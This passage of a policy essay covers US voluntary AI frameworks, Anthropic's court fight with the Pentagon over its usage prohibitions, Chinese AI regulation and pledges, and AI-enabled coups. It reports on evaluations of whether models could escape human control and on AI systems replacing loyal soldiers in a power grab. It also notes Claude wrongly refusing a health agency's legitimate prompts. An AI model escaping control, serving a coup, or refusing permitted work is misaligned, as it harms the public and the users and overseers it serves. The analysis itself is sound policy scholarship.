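The liberal Center for American Progress, where Conner also works, argues that this amounts to licensing because the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it, even though no single step creates a licence. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June and added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

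Heath points out in Just Security that mandatory licensing would need statutory authority, which the order doesn't invoke, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it without that authority. That may be why the arrangement works as it does. The government doesn't need a licensing law if it can make requests under a voluntary framework and use existing export controls against a model that worries it. A company could challenge the controls in court, but its model might be offline in the meantime.

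The June directive wasn't a punishment for leaving the framework. Anthropic says it had been working closely with the government on the approach behind the order. But the directive showed other developers that the government could remove a product within hours. No frontier company is publicly known to have refused a request since then, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. It is hard to call participation voluntary under those conditions, even if no company has faced a formal penalty for declining.

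If the criteria are undisclosed, outsiders also can't check whether officials are acting for safety or for political advantage. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or that holds back one company's model while releasing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The centre accepts that the June action may have been legitimate. Two facts suggest a real concern about security: OpenAI also had to wait, and the Commerce Department restored Fable 5 once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the government left other models with the same ability on the market while restricting a company it was already in a legal dispute with.

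Published criteria and a right of appeal would help distinguish the two motives. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

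### When a pledge leads to law and when it replaces it

| Instrument | Legal obligation | Precision | Who interprets and applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Low, with each company writing its own standards | Auditors the companies choose |
| SB 53 | To publish a framework and follow it | Up to the company | Attorney general and courts |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same | Up to the company, though the state can add reporting rules | Attorney general, courts and a state office |
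| AI Act and its code | To assess and reduce systemic risks | Fairly high in the code, but companies judge acceptable risk | AI Office and EU courts |
| June 2026 framework | None on paper | Unknown to the public | Federal officials |

The June framework is soft law by Abbott and Snidal's criteria, but it may constrain companies more than SB 53 does. Those criteria describe what a text contains, and the framework's force comes from powers outside its text.

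Abbott and Snidal think parties often choose soft law when they don't yet know how an agreement will affect them. Soft law lets them learn before they commit, and it can later become binding. SB 53 followed this path. According to its opening findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to copy. They also lowered the cost of complying with the law for companies that already had frameworks, which may be part of why Anthropic supported it.

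A law that makes a voluntary pledge binding can keep the pledge's weaknesses. California's SB 53 turned companies' promises into legal duties, but the companies still write those duties themselves. The law can also make federal guidance binding. If the state decides that a federal guidance document on incident reporting is at least as strict as its own rule, a developer can choose to follow that document instead, and failing to meet it then violates Californian law.

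But soft law doesn't always become hard law. Abbott and Snidal stress that parties may prefer soft law permanently, because hard law means giving up control over their own decisions. They are writing about states, which generally have to consent before an agreement can bind them more tightly, whereas a legislature can bind companies without their consent. Whether a pledge becomes law therefore depends largely on whether legislators still want to act once they have it, and research on environmental programmes suggests that a pledge can make them less willing to.

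Washington has so far treated pledges as a substitute for legislation. Duball calls the September accord a stopgap for legislation that Trump continues to oppose, and reports that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" when announcing it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier congressional report's proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Some legislators who wanted faster action also asked for a pledge. In KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, three urge frontier companies to agree on a safety framework immediately, because AI is likely to advance faster than the government can act.

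Their reasoning makes sense as long as the pledge is temporary. Public Citizen, a consumer group, responded to the Hugging Face break-in by saying that voluntary initiatives are no substitute for oversight. Legislators could reduce the risk that a pledge replaces oversight by giving the pledge an expiry date, which the September accord lacks, and drafting a law that would take effect after that date unless they voted otherwise.

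A pledge does the most harm when it comes with a ban on stricter rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to encourage AI development by "preempting or penalizing" burdensome state regulation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which expects states to challenge any concrete steps. The president can't repeal a state law by order, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws and left the September accord in place, American developers would no longer be legally required to follow their own safety frameworks.

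## Can a company's terms of use restrain a military?

A company can forbid a military to use its AI model for certain purposes, but it often can't see whether the military complies, and the military can usually buy a similar model from another company. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up two such prohibitions, and the Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models with those of rivals. The prohibitions may not have changed what American forces do with AI.

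### Google's pledge and OpenAI's ban

In 2017 the US Department of Defense began Project Maven, a programme that used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was one of the contractors. When employees learned of Google's involvement in 2018, several thousand signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. That June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. Within days it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

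After Google left Project Maven, Palantir and other contractors took over the work, and American forces came to use the system widely. In February 2025 Google dropped both promises, which its staff had pushed it to make seven years earlier. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with democratic governments to support national security.

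OpenAI changed its policy more quietly. Until January 2024 it banned "military and warfare" uses. It then removed those words but still forbade customers to use its models to harm people or develop weapons. By the end of that year it was working with the defence company Anduril on protection against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Neither Google nor OpenAI broke a contract by changing its policy, because each had written its own and could rewrite it.

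### Anthropic's two prohibitions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers, and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, explains that in lethal autonomous warfare a model might identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike on its own.

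The Pentagon at first accepted these terms, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every supplier's contract for AI services.

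Amodei opposed autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them and a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly because, in Anthropic's view, the law didn't account for AI's abilities. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

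Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

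### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement on February 27, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it had kept its own limits, including on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The part of the contract that OpenAI published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That is much weaker than Anthropic's prohibition, because it forbids only what the government already forbids itself. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood, so a later change of policy wouldn't loosen it. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involve staff with security clearances.

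In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Altman conceded within days that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company announced amendments. Under the new text, the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement.

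The amended surveillance terms were fairly close to what Anthropic had wanted, although the word "intentionally" may exempt information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. For weapons, OpenAI still relied on the government's own rules.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

A supplier has roughly three ways to limit what customers do with a model. It can train the model to refuse certain tasks, run separate software that monitors for misuse, and write prohibitions into the contract. Most of these methods work less well on a military network.

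| Layer | Ordinary commercial Claude | Claude on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuses some tasks | Tailored to government work, so it refuses less |
| Live safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Contract | Standard usage policy | Looser policy with the two prohibitions |

Training is the only layer that stays with the model wherever it is deployed, but it can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Training also suits some limits better than others. A model can learn not to explain how to make a nerve agent, but when someone asks it to sort a million phone records, it may be unable to tell whose they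 are or whether a court approved their collection.

The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's policy for military users was "a purely contractual limit" that the company couldn't enforce technologically. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model after delivering it. To update Claude, it has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

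The military would control everything an outsider might want to inspect, so Anthropic could not verify compliance itself and would probably learn of a breach only from a contractor, an official or a journalist. If it did find out, it could sue, end the contract or withhold its next model. Withholding the model could matter a good deal while models improve this fast.

Even raising questions about military use was risky for Anthropic. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, it had raised concerns with Palantir, a Pentagon contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that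 Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working.

OpenAI's arrangement might let it see more, because a company that runs a model in the cloud with its own safeguards can notice some kinds of misuse. The public doesn't know how much OpenAI's cleared staff can see or what they may do about misuse.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results within a month.

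| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb for tampering | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
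| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's case had largely collapsed. The case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

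Lin thought the government's behaviour didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and Michael was still negotiating after the designation. According to news reports cited in the ruling, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She also struck down the order to contractors, because the statute didn't let Hegseth forbid them to do unrelated business with the company. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

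The judges in Washington applied a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive, so only the company's actions counted. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, the judges read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something.

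In response to Anthropic's point that it had no remote off switch, the D.C. Circuit said that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The court also noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users' tasks more than once, and that the dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly and causing an operation to fail.

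A military can reasonably want tools that won't fail when it needs them. But Anthropic's two prohibitions were a poor example of that risk, because they were only written terms and couldn't have stopped Claude during an operation. A refusal built into the model could have, whether in the current version or a later one. The Pentagon tests new versions before using them, though tests may miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

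The two courts also read the same events differently. Lin emphasised officials' statements, including Trump's attack on a "radical left, woke company". Katsas emphasised the timing, noting that although Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, the Pentagon had given it a large contract and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon acted against the company only when the contract talks failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

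Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains less well why Hegseth told contractors to end even their civilian business with Anthropic, or why Trump barred Claude at agencies that had no objection to Anthropic's terms. Lin's case covered those orders, while the Washington case concerned only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the verbs around "manipulate" in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", show that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same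 designation. Because she thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, she didn't rule on free speech.

Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about supply-chain attacks, although "any person" gives the majority some support, since Congress had used the narrower "adversary" in the older statute. The law also requires the Pentagon to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", which might have limited the damage. But the majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. If courts usually accept that reason, the requirement won't protect many companies.

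The exclusion therefore remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20.

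### Who should decide how a military uses AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. There is a serious argument about democracy behind this accusation. Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, and Congress can withhold money, but neither can remove the chief executive of an AI company. A company that forbids autonomous weapons could later forbid the use of its model to defend an ally. If each supplier forbade different uses, soldiers would also need to know whose model they were using to know what they could do with it.

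Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the practice "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate terms to public institutions. It accepts that use restrictions are legal and common, but is wary of companies using their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security. Thayer (2026), of the pro-Trump think tank the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

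The worry about control has some basis in the negotiations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. If that is accurate, it was a bad offer, because no commander would want to telephone a supplier during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself, but an exception that depends on a phone call would give the company such a role.

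Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said it could still decline to sell its product for two uses. This is a much smaller claim than a right to veto military decisions, since the Pentagon was free to buy from other companies and soon did.

The word "lawful" also excludes less than it might seem to. No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. States have not agreed on a binding treaty either. American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has acknowledged buying phone location data this way. An AI system might use such data to follow millions of people, where a human analyst could follow only a few, and each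 purchase could still be legal. The government's own lawyers also make the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret.

These gaps in the law justify a company's refusal to help, but they don't make the company the right body to fill them. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, and nobody outside the company had a vote on that. Congress could write rules that apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon. Until it does, a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" is also making a choice about military force, because it agrees in advance to uses that the law doesn't yet address.

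The democratic objection seems strong against a company that tries to decide for everyone but weak against one that only refuses to take part. It supports the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude, which Lin also accepted. It gives much less support to punishing a company through its other customers. Even Thayer grants that a company may decline government business, and that right would mean little if a company could lose its other customers for using it.

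A company's limit on military use becomes harder to justify as it becomes more effective. A prohibition restrains a military most when no other supplier will do the work, which is also when a private company comes closest to having the veto Hegseth complained about. If every frontier company refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have trouble finding a replacement, but it could more fairly say that a handful of executives were making defence policy. If the companies agreed with each other to refuse, they might face an antitrust suit.

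### What the refusal cost and achieved

The Pentagon did replace Claude, but slowly. An order in early March gave military offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in mid-September officials still expected to need until October to finish the move. A frontier model supplier therefore has perhaps half a year's leverage over a determined customer. The work on Project Maven also went to other contractors.

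Nobody outside the government can say whether the refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous strike. The Pentagon has not said publicly that it wanted Claude for either, and if it does want a model for them, it now has suppliers with fewer objections. The refusal's most likely practical effect was the change to OpenAI's contract. OpenAI added the clause on surveillance only after the dispute had put the subject on front pages, and it might not have asked for one otherwise. The Pentagon's acceptance of the clause suggests that it objected less to a limit on surveillance than to Anthropic's insistence on setting the terms.

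Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reports. If so, the loss is at least ten times the maximum value of the disputed contract, and most of it must have come from other customers. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley, the government told the court in San Francisco that the designation under the older statute didn't stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But cautious contractors may avoid Claude for that work too. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

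Anthropic survived this comfortably, with two profitable quarters and a public sale of shares while the case was going on. The dispute also brought it admirers, and within days of the designation Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. It is hard to compare the effects of the lost contracts and the new subscribers, because Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast anyway.

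Still, this is the clearest case so far of a frontier company keeping a limit when it expected to be penalized for it. Three days before the deadline, Hegseth had told Amodei what would happen if Anthropic refused. That same week, on February 24, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development, so it gave up one costly commitment and kept another. It may have judged that pausing alone would be futile as well as expensive, whereas refusing two uses of Claude would at least keep Claude out of them. Conviction probably played a part too. Amodei told the Pentagon's negotiators that he would rather help them stop using Claude than remove the prohibitions.

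Other suppliers have seen how Anthropic was punished, and a company with less money, or with more of its business in defence, would find such a punishment much harder to bear. Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement applies to all these suppliers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers. The employees' brief shows considerable sympathy among the staff who build the rival models, but their employers have not adopted Anthropic's terms.

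The dispute also gave Congress a reason to act. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced a bill that would forbid the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or letting it kill without human authorisation. Such a law would bind the military whichever model it used, and a court or an inspector general could ask for records that no supplier is allowed to see. No such limit appears to have become law by early December.

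## Can voluntary commitments constrain an authoritarian state?

If Congress limits how the Pentagon uses AI, an American court can enforce the limit. Nobody inside China can enforce such a limit on the Chinese government, although it regulates AI companies more heavily than Washington does. "China regulates AI" can mean that the state has restricted companies, that companies have made safety pledges, or that the ruling Communist Party has limited its own use of AI. The state has restricted companies in many ways, and several companies have recently begun to act on their pledges, but the Party has hardly limited its own use.

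### Rules for Chinese companies

Since August 2023, companies that offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public have had to register it with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the process to licensing and counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. The underlying regulation requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites subversion or damages the national image. According to Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), developers in practice have to keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and filter their models' output.

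Companies must also label AI-generated content. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) describes tighter enforcement of this duty. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, has penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). In April 2026, ten institutions led by the industry ministry ordered universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). The Future of Life Institute concluded in December 2025 that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

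Most of this regulation addresses the dangers that worry the Party most. The American think tank SCSP argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Chinese developers usually worry less about a future capability threshold than about breaking a rule on politically sensitive content, which could ruin their business.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the government's most explicit text on catastrophic risk, is not legally binding. The first version, from 2024, described a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A third version appeared in September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought such a framework might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering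 the whole life cycle of AI.

### Pledges by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and be more open about what their models can and can't do. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found the text so similar to the Seoul commitments that he thought they had directly inspired it. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese ones don't include setting thresholds for intolerable risk. Singer suggests that the government may have considered such thresholds too restrictive when it wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

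The alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, so companies may find it hard to decline the alliance's pledges. Eight platforms signed a separate pledge with Beijing's consumer association after a three-month probe found problems such as undisclosed AI-generated hosts, according to MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025). Chinese pledges can also lead to law, as voluntary safety frameworks did in California. Singer traces binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations and a joint pledge that the alliance's working groups produced in 2019 and 2020.

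For some time the safety pledges seem to have changed little. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reported that no Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. They also noted that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of the domestic commitments. A reader objected that this round was only a work plan, and that DeepSeek and others had recently disclosed how they were carrying out the first. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers had published safety reports for only about 31 of them (3.6%).

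Several Chinese companies did more in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of extreme risks. DeepSeek had a third party test whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Zhipu released the weights of its GLM 5.3 model in stages after security reviews.

Moonshot went further and gave up a capability by removing hacking-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. It didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). A week earlier, the government had proposed banning exports of AI that generates malware, but Moonshot must have changed its training data well before the proposal came out. It may have been responding to the background threat of such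 a rule, or it may have had reasons of its own.

### What binds the party-state?

China's rules on facial recognition are fairly strict for companies and vague about the state. Since June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) have required apps and websites to offer an alternative to facial recognition for verifying identity. They also require organisations to keep facial data on the device that collected it. But as Gülen (2025) points out, it is unclear from the rules whether state agencies are exempt. The CAC issued them jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and is one of the main users of the technology.

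China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers state bodies and requires them to stay within their legal powers when they handle personal data. If they don't, the main remedy is an order from a higher state body or a data regulator. Citizens can sue officials, but the courts answer to the Party, and in 2017 the head of the supreme court urged judges to reject judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

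SCSP likewise observes that every institution with a say over AI ultimately answers to the same Party centre, and that public Chinese military doctrine offers little evidence of anyone pressing for restraint. President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but outsiders cannot check that promise. Beijing has also joined statements calling for AI that respects cultural diversity, yet Wang cites Australian research which found that the government already uses language models to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities.

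### The sceptical argument

Sceptics can explain this pattern with an argument that applies to any authoritarian government:

1. A promise constrains a government only if someone can make it pay for breaking the promise.
2. Those who can do this are courts, a free press, voters and organised opposition.
3. An authoritarian government controls these or has eliminated them.
4. Its promises therefore constrain it only for as long as they suit it.

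The third premise is close to true by definition. The second is easier to dispute, because a leader can also be punished by members of the ruling elite and by foreigners who control something the government needs.

Political scientists have studied the role of elites through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public promise. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon asked why one state would believe another's threat to fight. If a leader could lose office for backing down, bluffing is risky, so rivals have more reason to believe the threat. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders face higher audience costs and can therefore make more believable threats.

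Jessica Weeks disagreed in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). Many dictators depend on party officials or generals who can remove them. According to Weeks, a leader faces audience costs if these people can coordinate and disapprove of backing down, and if foreigners can see that they might act. She compared how often states resisted threats from different kinds of government, and found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies, including single-party states. The exceptions included personalist dictatorships, in which the leader controls the careers, and often the lives, of anyone who might organise a challenge.

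China was a good example of a single-party state when Weeks wrote. Since then Xi has abolished the presidential term limit and purged many senior officers, which probably brings China closer to a personalist dictatorship. A promise about AI also fits Weeks's conditions badly. Most officials would never learn that a secret military system violated it. Those who did might approve, especially if they thought the United States had forced the promise on China. Elites seem more likely to punish a leader for a visible disaster than for a broken promise.

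### The evidence from human rights treaties

Governments have promised restraint in human rights treaties for decades, so researchers can check how they behaved afterwards. These treaties are legally binding, but their monitoring bodies can do little more than criticise. If the treaties don't restrain autocracies, a voluntary declaration on AI is unlikely to do better.

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries' ratification of human rights treaties with their records on issues such as torture, genocide and fair trials. Ratification was often associated with no improvement, and sometimes with a worse record than she would otherwise have expected. She suggested that governments may ratify partly to relieve outside pressure, which leaves them less reason to change.

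One weakness of the method is that monitors look harder for abuse than they used to, so a country can get a worse score without behaving any worse. Christopher Fariss corrected for this in 2014 and found that countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture tended to treat people better. His result weakens the claim that treaties backfire, but it doesn't show that they restrain dictators, because it covers all kinds of countries.

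In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons argued that human rights treaties work mainly by giving a country's own people something to demand, in court or through protest. She found the clearest improvements in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so. People in stable democracies already had most of these rights, while people in stable autocracies couldn't safely demand them. This strongly supports the sceptical argument, because the treaties had the least effect where governments controlled the people who would have had to enforce them.

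In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argue that rulers who torture sign the convention to show opponents how far they will go to stay in office, which leads some opponents to give up. Signing is a risk because the convention obliges other countries to prosecute or extradite torturers, so a ruler who signs and keeps torturing could be prosecuted after losing power. British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998, and the case against him relied on the convention. In Hollyer and Rosendorff's model, the governments that torture most are the most likely to sign. Their data also fit the prediction that signatories survive longer in office.

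A voluntary AI declaration wouldn't even send this signal, because nobody can be arrested for breaking one. An authoritarian government can sign it for good publicity at almost no risk. As with the REAIM text, outsiders learn more when a government declines to commit. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and had still not ratified it more than 25 years later, which suggests that it sees some disadvantage in ratifying.

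### Facial recognition and protest

Research on China suggests that AI is already weakening protest, one of the forces that could hold the government to its word. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether local authorities buy facial recognition to control protest, and whether it works. They used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog.

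After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology. The researchers measured its effect using the weather, which affects whether people protest but has nothing to do with politics. Weather that normally favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than simply comparing places with and without the technology, which might differ in many other ways.

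The companies that won these contracts then produced more new software, for commercial customers as well as for the government, and became more likely to export. So the purchases helped the government suppress unrest and helped the industry grow. Such a government would lose both benefits if it gave up this use of AI at an outsider's request.

The study's record of unrest comes from news reports, so if local authorities that bought cameras also tightened censorship, protest would seem to fall more than it did. Surveillance also doesn't prevent all protest. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID restrictions, and the government lifted most of them within weeks. The economy was suffering and the virus was already spreading, so the protests may not have been decisive. Still, even this government seems to have had some reason to worry about public anger.

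### Ruling with fewer people

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators, but other units carried out the massacre. Extreme orders are still risky, because a ruler can't be sure in advance who will obey.

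AI could remove that uncertainty. If software can read everyone's messages, write the reports and eventually control armed robots, a ruler needs far fewer willing people. The police and the soldiers would lose their power, and so would the elites in Weeks's account, because a leader who doesn't need generals has little to fear from them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and they stress that it also applies to established democracies. They identify three ways a small group could seize power:

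- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person.
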